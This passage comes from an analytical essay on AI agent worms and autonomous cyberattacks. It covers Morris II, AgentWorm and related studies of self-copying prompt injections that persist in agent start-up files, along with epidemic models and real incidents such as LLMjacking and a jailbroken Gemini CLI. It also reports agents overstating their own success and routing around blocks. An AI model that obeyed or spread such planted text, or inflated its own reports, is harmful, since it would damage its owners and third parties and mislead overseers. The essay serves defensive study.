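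P = (1 − ε²)ⁿ

With the same error rate, the chance of completing all twenty steps rises to 95%. Noticing a failure matters as much as being able to retry, so an unattended system needs some way to judge success.

Retries help even more when one success is enough. If an attempt works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the Toronto worm's success rate of 44% per attempt, five attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues, without measuring it, that attackers can therefore tolerate many failures as long as attempts are cheap and targets are plentiful. This applies well to a worm, which can give up on one machine and try the next. It applies less well to a goal planted in the company's coding agent, which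 has only one repository to work in and may leave a rejected change for an employee to read each time it fails.

### Why failures come in groups

Both retry formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In practice, some targets are harder to compromise than others. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the machines in a network and only 8% of the time on the other half. The average is still 44%, but five attempts at each machine would capture almost all the easy ones and only 34% of the hard ones. That is about 67% overall, instead of the 94% expected if every attempt had a 44% chance.

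In the Toronto experiment, the worm succeeded in 44% of all attempts, but when the researchers averaged the success rates of individual machines, they got 52% for published software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses. The averages are higher because the worm captured easy machines quickly and then stopped attacking them, while its failures accumulated on the hard ones. The worm was also short of time. If each captured machine accounts for one success, it made only about 1.6 attempts per machine in seven days.

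A failed attempt can also spoil the next one. Some of the worm's correct attacks failed because the target had stopped responding, probably after an earlier agent's attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which an early mistake spreads through both the text an agent reads and the environment it works in. The paper's system saves the two together, so an agent can return to an earlier state and try again with what it learned from the failure. This raised the success rate on long tasks. An intruder usually can't do this. The coding agent could reverse a bad change to a file, but a colleague who had seen the change would still know about it.

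Mistakes that remain in the context cause more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and that telling them to check their work did not completely fix this. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed runs in software engineering and computer use. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, and the rest followed from earlier ones. By the last third, 39% were new. The paper attributes much of the danger to agents rarely correcting their first error.

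The Toronto design partly addresses this problem. Each call to the model receives only a selection of the history, and when one copy gives up on a machine, another may try later with a fresh line of reasoning. These attempts are more independent than repeated attempts in one session, but not fully independent, because every copy uses the same model and would share its gaps in knowledge.

Dependence can also help the attacker, because a password found on one machine may open several others and turn likely failures into successes. The run with the leaked passwords was an extreme case.

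### Whether the goal stays the same

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal in its instructions without making any obvious mistake. This is called goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested for it by putting agents in situations with competing goals and following them for more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more in settings that required them to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. The experiments suggested that agents became more likely to continue patterns in their context as it grew.

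Newer models are better at keeping to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often kept drifting in the same direction.

The experimenters gave all these agents their goals, and none had been compromised, so applying the results to an implant takes some guesswork. If an attacker's instruction enters the context only once, a long run of ordinary work for employees could well crowd it out. A note that the harness reloads each session is more likely to keep influencing the agent, because the agent starts from the attacker's wording every time. The inherited drift also suggests that a record of past work might keep a new model serving the attacker even after someone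 has deleted the original note. In *MemoryDojo*, agents saved later copies of the planted instruction, but the study did not test whether a record of past behaviour alone would be enough.

### How long a task can models complete?

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks comes from the research group METR. Its researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. METR (2026) describes a steady exponential increase in time horizons and reports new estimates based on a larger set of tasks.

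Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete with 50% success: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability. This objection is fair if the question is whether a company should trust a model with its work, but it is less reassuring to a defender, since an attacker who can retry may be satisfied with 50%.

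METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found models weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

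Two critics doubt that the figures should be read literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI data to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that from June to October the length of the tasks they completed grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

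A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a system can run unattended. The Toronto worm ran for a week on a small open model published in 2025, because it made many separate attacks and failing at one did not end the run. METR measures models that receive their task openly, so its figures are relevant to what a subverted system could do if it kept a planted goal, but they don't show how long it would pursue that goal. An implant stored in notes uses whatever model the company runs, so when the company upgrades its coding agent, the attacker may get a more capable one too.

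An agent's weak judgement probably matters more for some planted goals than for others. An agent can check whether it has copied a file or taken control of a machine, and models are improving quickly at tasks with such clear results. It has much less to check when the goal is to quietly advance a politician's interests, so I expect it would find that goal much harder to pursue for long without direction.

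## How does a compromise spread from one system to another?

An attacker who wants to reach many systems can compromise something they all install, poison something they all read, or plant text that one agent passes to the next. The attack is a worm only if it passes directly between agents. Researchers have built such worms for email assistants and for general-purpose agents, and in the laboratory these worms can spread through several systems with no further help. How far they spread depends heavily on which models the agents run and on how well each model preserves the text it passes on.

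### Three routes to many systems

Suppose the outsider who wanted one company's access keys now wants keys from a thousand companies. The outsider could publish a useful extension for coding agents, or an altered model, that already contains the false policy about where to put keys. The ordinary download service would then copy this implant to every company that installs the extension or model.

If the agents are clean when the companies install them, the outsider might instead poison a memory service or document collection that many of them consult. The attack spreads only as far as the poisoned contents are shared. Matsuoka notes that poisoning one agent's private memory stays a local problem unless something synchronises, clones or transmits the contents.

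A compromise can also pass directly from one agent to another, even if they share no supplier or memory. An infected agent puts the attacker's text into an email, a chat message or a piece of code. Another agent reads it, stores it and later sends it on. Unlike the Toronto worm, which spread by breaking into each machine and installing a program, this method relies on uninfected agents copying the text themselves.

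Matsuoka separates these routes because closing one leaves the others open. A company that blocks all messages between its agents can still download a compromised extension, and checking every download won't protect an agent that later reads a poisoned document. The distinction also affects how investigators should interpret a sudden wave of failures. If a thousand agents contain the same dormant rule, one widely circulated email could activate it in all of them, which might look like an epidemic even though no agent infected another.

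### Email that copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a text worm for email assistants and named it Morris II after the 1988 worm. The attacker's text has three parts. One is a jailbreak, meaning wording that gets a model to disregard its own rules. Another tells the model to reproduce the whole text in its output, and the last gives it a harmful task. Cohen and colleagues describe the effect as:

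G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → p ‖ x

Here G is the model, *x* is the attacker's text, *w* and *y* are the ordinary material around it, *p* is the result of the harmful task, and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. Because *x* is in both the input and the output, one model's output can infect the next model that reads it.

The attacker starts by emailing one user, whose assistant stores the message in a database that it searches when writing replies. Later, the user asks the assistant to reply to someone else. The search retrieves the attacker's email as background, and the model copies its text into the reply, along with private details from other retrieved emails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply in its own database and can then spread the text in the same way.

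The worm can spread only through an application that accepts messages from outside, stores them automatically, exchanges messages with other copies of the application, and uses the stored messages when it writes. Cohen and colleagues say that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google Workspace fit this description, but they tested the worm only on software they had written, to avoid releasing it.

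This kind of spread is passive because it depends on retrieval. An infected assistant does nothing until a new message leads it to search the database, and it passes the worm on only if the search returns the attacker's email. A blog post about the paper, *morris ii rag poisoning at ecosystem scale*, reports a retrieval rate of 77.1% when the email's opening mentioned the victim's company and 19.5% when the opening was a generic greeting.

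The first version of the paper also demonstrated active spread, which needs no retrieval. Some applications use the model's output to decide what to do next, such as whether to forward a message. Text hidden in an image attached to an infected email could steer that decision, so the assistant forwarded the email as soon as it processed it.

For a later version, the team used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. About one in five of the emails that an infected assistant generated compromised a new assistant. Matsuoka also reports a test of 20 successive hops from one assistant to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying the text and doing the harmful task nearly 100% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell to 64%, a drop of only about 2% per hop if the loss was spread evenly. Both models are now old. Cohen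 and colleagues have also built a detector for outputs that resemble their inputs.

The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen 2025), reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, that would take about 100 generated emails to different people, so the speed depends on how much email the victims send. In some versions, it also depends on whether users check the assistant's drafts before sending them, since they could have noticed a long block of strange text at the end. Cohen and colleagues still call the worm "zero-click" because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link.

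The stolen details also went to the recipients of the infected emails, who were mostly the victim's contacts. The attack did not send the details back to the attacker. This suits someone who wants to embarrass a company, but a thief would need another way to collect the details.

### Agents that work together

Morris II moved between separate users. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether text could spread among agents inside one application, where one agent might read documents, another search a database and another write code. Usually only the agent that reads documents takes in anything from outside, so a developer might assume that the others are safe.

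They ran 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages through chains of agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both since replaced by much stronger models. In some chains every agent saw the full message history, while in others each saw only part of it. They compared a self-copying malicious text with one that didn't instruct agents to copy it. When agents saw only part of the history, the text without that instruction rarely got beyond the second agent, whereas the self-copying text could continue down the chain. The self-copying text's success rate was still about 20% lower than when agents shared the full history, because a single agent that failed to copy it stopped it from spreading further.

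Telling agents to copy the malicious text could also hinder the attack. Stealing data required one agent to read the malicious document, another to fetch the records and a third to write code to send them out. When agents shared the full history and the chain had more than three of them, the text without copying instructions worked slightly better. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

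Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached every agent after about five rounds in the town of 10 and about six in the town of 20, but only when the infectious text also made agents rate it as important. Each agent retrieved just three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. Without the inflated rating, newer memories presumably crowded the text out, and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. A worm that spreads through conversation therefore has to persist inside each agent as well as pass between them.

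### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on a real agent framework. The researchers attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging services. It had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and browse the web, and it stores its personality and working rules in start-up files. The researchers left its code and default settings unchanged and ran several copies on an isolated testbed, where the copies could communicate only through simulated chat channels.

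They set up one infected agent by hand and let it talk to a clean one. The worm could travel by three routes:

- The infected agent shared a link to a web page containing the attacker's text.
- It recommended a malicious extension, which OpenClaw calls a skill, from a public marketplace.
- It sent the text directly in a chat message and asked the other agent to adopt it.

All three routes were meant to get the clean agent to write the text into its own start-up file. The researchers combined the routes with three harmful tasks (collecting information about the machine, wasting computing power, and fetching orders from an attacker's web address) and five models. They ran 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversational turns.

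A trial counted as a success only if the text was in the start-up file, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent included the text in its answer to a routine message in a fresh channel. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall.

| Model | Web page | Extension | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
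| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Extensions worked best for every model except Minimax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most of the web pages and direct messages, but the attack succeeded in 90% of its extension trials. One plausible reason is that extensions normally come with set-up instructions, which users would expect an agent to follow. This route combines direct spread between agents with spread through a shared component, since one agent recommends the extension to another but the marketplace delivers it. If the marketplace removed the extension, the infected agents would be recommending something that no longer existed.

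In the trials run by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, success varied with the harmful task as well as the route. With direct messages, GLM-5 completed the whole cycle in 62% of trials when the task was to collect information about the machine, but in 16% when it was to fetch orders from a web address. These figures don't support their claim that success depended entirely on the route.

#### Persistence and repeated attempts

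The text survived every restart in the tests, but the harmful task ran on only about 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. An owner who restarted an agent once and saw nothing wrong could have mistakenly concluded that it was not compromised.

Repeated attempts raised success much more for some models than for others. With up to three attempts instead of one, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 54% to 78%, while GLM-5's rose only from 48% to 56%. If GLM-5's attempts had been independent, at least one of three would have succeeded 86% of the time, so its failures were correlated, like those of the Toronto worm.

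AgentWorm comes close to meeting all four tests that define this subject. The infected agents belonged to somebody else, the implant lasted, and nobody sent further orders in two of the three harmful tasks. The third task was to fetch orders, which restores the attacker's direction. The evidence for the fourth test, adaptation, is weaker. When the other agent hesitated, the infected agent wrote a follow-up message to suit the conversation, which is a change of method towards the same end. But the attack relied on fixed templates, and the paper attributes much of the gain from retrying to chance variation in the models' answers. The experiment didn't measure how much changing the method helped beyond simply retrying.

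#### How copying wears the text out

The 63% figure measures only one infection and whether the new host then sends the text out. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops to see how far the worm would travel.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Extension | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

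When an attack spreads through a web page or an extension, the infected agent only has to share a link or a name, and every new victim reads the original text. In a direct message, each model has to write the text out again, and models tend to paraphrase. The wording became less authoritative from one agent to the next, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague. The instructions for changing the start-up file also became vaguer. Researchers call this semantic decay, and it happened even though the infected agent asked each victim to paste back its new settings and compared them word by word with the original.

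Morris II lost much less over 20 hops, but it ran in simpler software built for the experiment. The AgentWorm paper overlooks that test when it describes earlier self-replicating attacks as limited to a single hop. AgentWorm's chains appear to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the one the worm infected most easily, so chains of more resistant models would probably be shorter.

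Decay limits a worm's spread, but it also makes each copy different, so signature scanning is even less useful. A worm that passes on a link is easier to search for and works only while somebody hosts the linked page.

### Carriers

An infected agent can spread a worm even if it cannot carry out the worm's harmful task. AgentWorm writes two separate entries into the agent's start-up file. One runs the harmful task at the start of each session, and the other makes the agent include the worm in its ordinary messages. If something blocks the task, the second entry can still spread the worm.

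Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest example of an agent spreading the worm without carrying out its harmful task. It wrote the worm's text into its start-up file in 65% of trials, ran the task in 48% and passed the text on in 55%, so it spread the worm without running the task in at least 7% of trials. Kimi often accepted the new settings but refused to run the suspicious command after a restart. Zhang, Wei and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". When the researchers blocked the commands altogether, infected agents still spread the text.

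Suppose the software company also has a support assistant that answers customers and files bug reports. It has no access to the code, so the company may not worry much about it. If the assistant picks up a worm meant to move access keys, it can't do so, and nobody notices anything wrong. But it may still copy the worm's text into a bug report, which is read by the coding agent that has the keys. Matsuoka similarly points out that agents that try and fail to delete files can still infect others with more authority.

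A carrier can also become harmful later if its owner gives it new permissions. Counting the damaged systems would underestimate the outbreak, because a worm with carriers visibly damages only some of the systems it reaches.

### From one platform to another

OpenClaw's agents all load much the same files, which helps a worm spread. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, to find out whether it depended on OpenClaw. Hermes scans extensions before installing them, and it blocked the original versions every time. After the researchers rewrote the extension, it completed the cycle in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for extensions on OpenClaw using the same model.

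Another design difference helped Hermes. It loads only a short description of each extension at the start and opens the rest when a conversation needs it, so it often didn't read the attacker's text. The researchers couldn't test the web-page route because Hermes blocks addresses on a private network, and their test pages were on one. It is therefore unknown whether a page on the public internet would have worked.

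The Hermes trials tested the attack on a different platform, but the researchers adapted it by hand. In their May 2026 study, Zha and Wang claim that a worm crossed between platforms without such adaptation. It spread over three hops among three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still fixing the problem. When a framework checked its file of scheduled tasks, the model read the attacker's text and posted a message in a shared channel, where agents on other frameworks could read it and save their own version. The infected agent didn't need to select a victim or identify the software other agents used.

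Zha and Wang also tried to reduce semantic decay. They used one model to propose wordings, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as an agent would, and a third to judge whether the result still had the intended effect. If this works as well as they say, the decay in AgentWorm's direct messages comes from the particular text used, and a patient attacker could reduce it.

The two studies are hard to compare because Zha and Wang describe much of their evidence only in general terms. Their three successful hops show that a crossing is possible, but without the number of failed attempts, nobody can tell how likely it is. Zha and Wang also report that an agent with few permissions got a more powerful one to act for it, since agents tend to treat messages from other agents as ordinary work. AgentWorm's carriers would be more dangerous in a system where this can happen.

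| | AgentWorm | Zha and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | OpenClaw, with a smaller test on Hermes | Three unnamed frameworks |
| Where the text stays | Start-up file | Mainly scheduled task files |
| Crossing between platforms | Not tested within one chain | Yes, over three hops |
| Response to paraphrasing | Checks the victim's copy, or passes on a link or extension | Tests wordings against simulated summaries |
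| Success rates | 2,250 trials, reported by model and route | Largely qualitative |

A compromise can also spread between coding agents, because they already exchange code. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration in which the attacker's text spread between coding assistants through code repositories, which both stored the text and delivered it to the next assistant. This method would work well against the software company, since its agent reads repositories all day and other companies may copy its code.

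Other researchers have had much less success. *Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for text that would spread through posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The only mild success came after the researchers used a script to insert the text into an agent's personality file. That agent's posts then spread the text to a second agent about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and not at all with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers didn't test whether the text would spread further. They concluded that a very powerful worm of this kind is unlikely to appear in the wild at present.

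AgentWorm included no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which probably explains part of the difference. The settings also differed. An AgentWorm victim faced up to three attempts of eight turns each from an agent that answered its questions, while an agent on a social network sees only one post among many. I expect most encounters between agents in real use to fall between these two, but closer to the post.

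### When an outbreak grows

Whether a worm spreads widely depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes before somebody cleans it. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. An outbreak tends to grow at first if the number is above one and to die out if it is below one.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate how many agents one infected agent infects per round by multiplying its contacts by the attack's success rate. Assuming five contacts per round, they get 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They then use these rates to project the spread among 40,000 agents. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% of all agents end up infected even with Kimi-K2.5. If owners clean half of the infected agents per round, the infected share settles between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

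I wouldn't put much weight on these projections. The five contacts are an assumption, and the success rates come from a quiet test channel with no people in it. According to the paper, real channels carry other traffic, somebody might notice an odd request to change settings, and real spread would be slower. With one contact per round instead of five, and half the infected agents cleaned each round, the worm dies out in the same calculation (using the average success rate).

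The projection also assumes all agents are alike. Matsuoka works through an example with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents mostly work alone but read some of what the networked ones produce. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. Each is the average number of new, lasting infections that one infected agent causes before its removal.

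| Infected agent | New networked infections | New isolated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The worm would die out if each class could infect only its own members, because each infected agent would then cause fewer than one new infection on average (0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for isolated ones). It grows because each class also infects the other. Suppose 100 networked agents are infected. On average they infect 75 networked agents and 40 isolated ones. Those then infect about 78 networked agents (75 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.55) and 48 isolated ones (75 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.45). The table below continues the calculation and repeats it for the same example with better controls, where a networked agent causes 0.35 networked and 0.08 isolated infections, and an isolated agent causes 0.10 networked and 0.12 isolated infections.

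| Generation | Networked | Isolated | Total | Total with better controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 115 | 43 |
| 2 | 78 | 48 | 126 | 17 |
| 3 | 85 | 53 | 138 | 6 |
| 4 | 93 | 58 | 151 | 2 |

After a few generations, the proportions of the two classes settle down and each total is a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of infection rates. It does the job of the reproduction number when there is more than one class. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it is:

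λ = [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

The original numbers give λ = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 = 1.092, so new infections grow by about 9% per generation and double about every eight generations. With better controls, λ = (0.47 + √0.0849) / 2 = 0.381, so each generation is about 38% the size of the one before.

Following the infection from one class to the other and back makes it easier to see why the first outbreak grows. One infected networked agent starts a chain within its own class that eventually includes 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, counting itself. These four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of the 1.6 starts a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, agents in the isolated class, and each member of that chain infects 0.55 networked agents. The result is 1.6 × 1.8 × 0.55, or about 1.6, new networked infections for the one at the start. More generally, when *a* and *d* are both below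 one, an outbreak grows if:

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

In the original example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. With better controls, the left side falls to 0.008 and the right side rises to 0.572. If a company tests its support assistants only against one another, and its coding agents only against one another, the worm could die out in both tests and still cause an outbreak once the company connects the two groups.

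The eigenvalue describes only the average course of an early outbreak. A single infected agent may infect no others, and growth slows as clean agents become scarce. The eigenvalue also leaves out infections from a compromised extension or model, because no infected agent caused them. To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to measure how often different kinds of agents read one another's output and how often the reader keeps the text. AgentWorm measured how often infection succeeded once two agents were already communicating, but it assumed the number of contacts.

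## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

Criminals and spies now run agents that attack real networks for hours or days with little direction, and some have changed their methods when defenders blocked them. In most documented cases, the attackers supplied the agent themselves. In the clearest case of attackers altering a victim's own AI tool, the change only launched ordinary malware. The agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 worked for days without direction, but no attacker had sent them.

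### Stealing a model to do the planning

In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. An attack program found it and sent it the complete instructions meant for a real model. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. They came with about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into web applications, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling a botnet. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent was also instructed to install cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines and keep looking for new victims.

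The honeypot recorded the instructions but ran none of the tools, so the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of whether the agent could do it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Symantec found no new techniques in the instructions, only a new combination. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a widespread campaign that stole data, but notes that Symantec gave no number of victims. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but these came from everyone who probed it, and most were searches for open models or attempts to use stolen keys.

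Using somebody else's model without permission is called LLMjacking. The owner pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and avoids bans from model providers. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. Nearly half of them could take automated actions as well as write text. Between March and May, the security company Zenity Labs saw three operators take over exposed servers. One operator sent a 140,000-character message that loaded a whole attack framework and aimed it at a French auction site.

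According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google's incident responders at Mandiant handled cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

The LLMjacking attack that Symantec captured used an attacker-supplied agent running on stolen computing power, much like the Toronto worm. LLMjacking can look like the subversion of a victim's learning system because the victim's model does the attacker's planning, but in this attack the goal and the tools came from the attacker's harness, and nothing in the request needed to change the model. If the owner sets a password, the attacker loses access to the model, which contains no implant to remove. The harness can then search for another model.

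An agent that steals access to AI models can use it to keep itself running. Symantec thought the tools for finding leaked keys pointed to a design "meant to sustain itself". Amazon's decoys later captured similar behavior between 3 October and 5 November 2026, when agents searched for keys to AI models and used the stolen keys to run more searches, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems.

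Other attackers may avoid model providers, as the Toronto worm did. Google suspects that a group linked to China compromised cloud accounts to run an openly available model there, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

### How much direction attackers still give

In Operation Snowball, an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centres and cloud services. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malware, published its findings on 8 November 2026. It had come across the attacker's working directory, which anyone on the internet could open, and found more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions, which record what the human operator did.

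According to Infosecurity Magazine, the operator wrote brief messages in Chinese, such as "Go on" and "Stop". The operator also chose a range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear concluded that the operator had delegated the intrusion and checked in occasionally. The agent still received some human direction, though much less than a botnet gets.

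When security software blocked a tool for carrying traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement without instructions from the operator. This is close to James's test of blocking the usual route, except that here a real defender blocked it. Infosecurity Magazine does not say whether the replacement worked.

The attacker had also given the agent a way to keep score. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the agent treated the campaign as a game, awarding itself up to 50 points for getting into a server and 2,000 for getting into a security platform. It had 3,725 points when Malbear found it, but this total may be wrong because the agent kept its own score.

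Claims about the damage need the same caution. Știrile ProTV states that the agent got access to millions of patient records, but Infosecurity Magazine attributes this claim to the agent's own reports. Malbear does not say in its post whether it checked the claims with any victim, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. Like the Toronto worm's model, the agent may have assumed it had access it lacked.

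Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes another case, researched by the security company TrendAI. A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to control eight computers in a dental clinic. He stored standing instructions, including one to save any passwords the agent found, in a memory file that the harness reloaded at the start of each session. The instructions stayed in force across more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026.

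A planted note would work the same way in the company's coding agent, but bandcampro was running Gemini himself and kept setting its tasks. When defenders' software began blocking his botnet's connections, he gave Gemini a single instruction to migrate. It set up a new command-and-control server in six minutes and fixed several faults without his help. Three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes stored the whole operation, and a new session could use them to rebuild the server elsewhere.

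In a campaign investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, one chat message started an agent's attacks. When its first attack failed, the agent researched other targets, chose a different product and obtained attack code for it. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that login checks then stopped the agent, and the operator went back to conventional attacks by hand. The operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets in all, and IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. These figures don't give the agent's success rate, because some of the attempts were manual and Unit 42 may have missed some successes.

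### Frameworks that anyone can download

These attackers needed a harness as well as a model, and several harnesses are now freely available. A developer released one, ARTEX, in July 2026, supposedly for authorised penetration testing, in which companies pay people to look for weaknesses by attacking their systems. The operator connects a model, since ARTEX has none of its own, and writes an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX's agents then turn the objective into commands.

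On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The developer withdrew the original on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, though that figure doesn't show how many were being used by criminals.

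News reports differ on one of the largest attacks in the alert. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA report that attackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers and gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describe only attempted sign-ins to those accounts. The second account is more cautious, since the attempts may have failed. The reports agree that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

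Google's report of November 2026 describes the criminal system that operated with the least human direction. Its analysts found exploit_agent on an exposed server, which also held data stolen from victims. The system is a set of agents that compares popular web applications before and after a security patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, then writes and runs an attack. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. A comment in one of the system's files described it as a pilot, and it seems to follow the same sequence for each patch. The case is strong evidence that an attack can run without human direction, but weaker evidence that the system would find another method if that sequence failed.

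Other investigators describe similar speed. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) investigates agents that breached a company's network within hours. OffSeq's report of the same title gives the time as 10 hours and adds that the attacker then used the victim's own cloud AI services. Google's September report describes a criminal group whose agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers breaches by attackers using Cairn, another open-source framework.

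An intrusion that finishes in an afternoon is weak evidence about whether an objective lasts. Speed also makes these agents easier to notice. According to Google, the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents using standard tools left distinct traces. This may not matter to an attacker who needs only three hours, but an implant that has to stay in a company's coding agent for a year must be harder to detect.

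### Tampering with victims' own tools

Google's November report describes the real case closest to that of the invented software company. A suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies. Once inside, they changed settings files in the companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code would automatically download a malicious program called SOMBERMEME.

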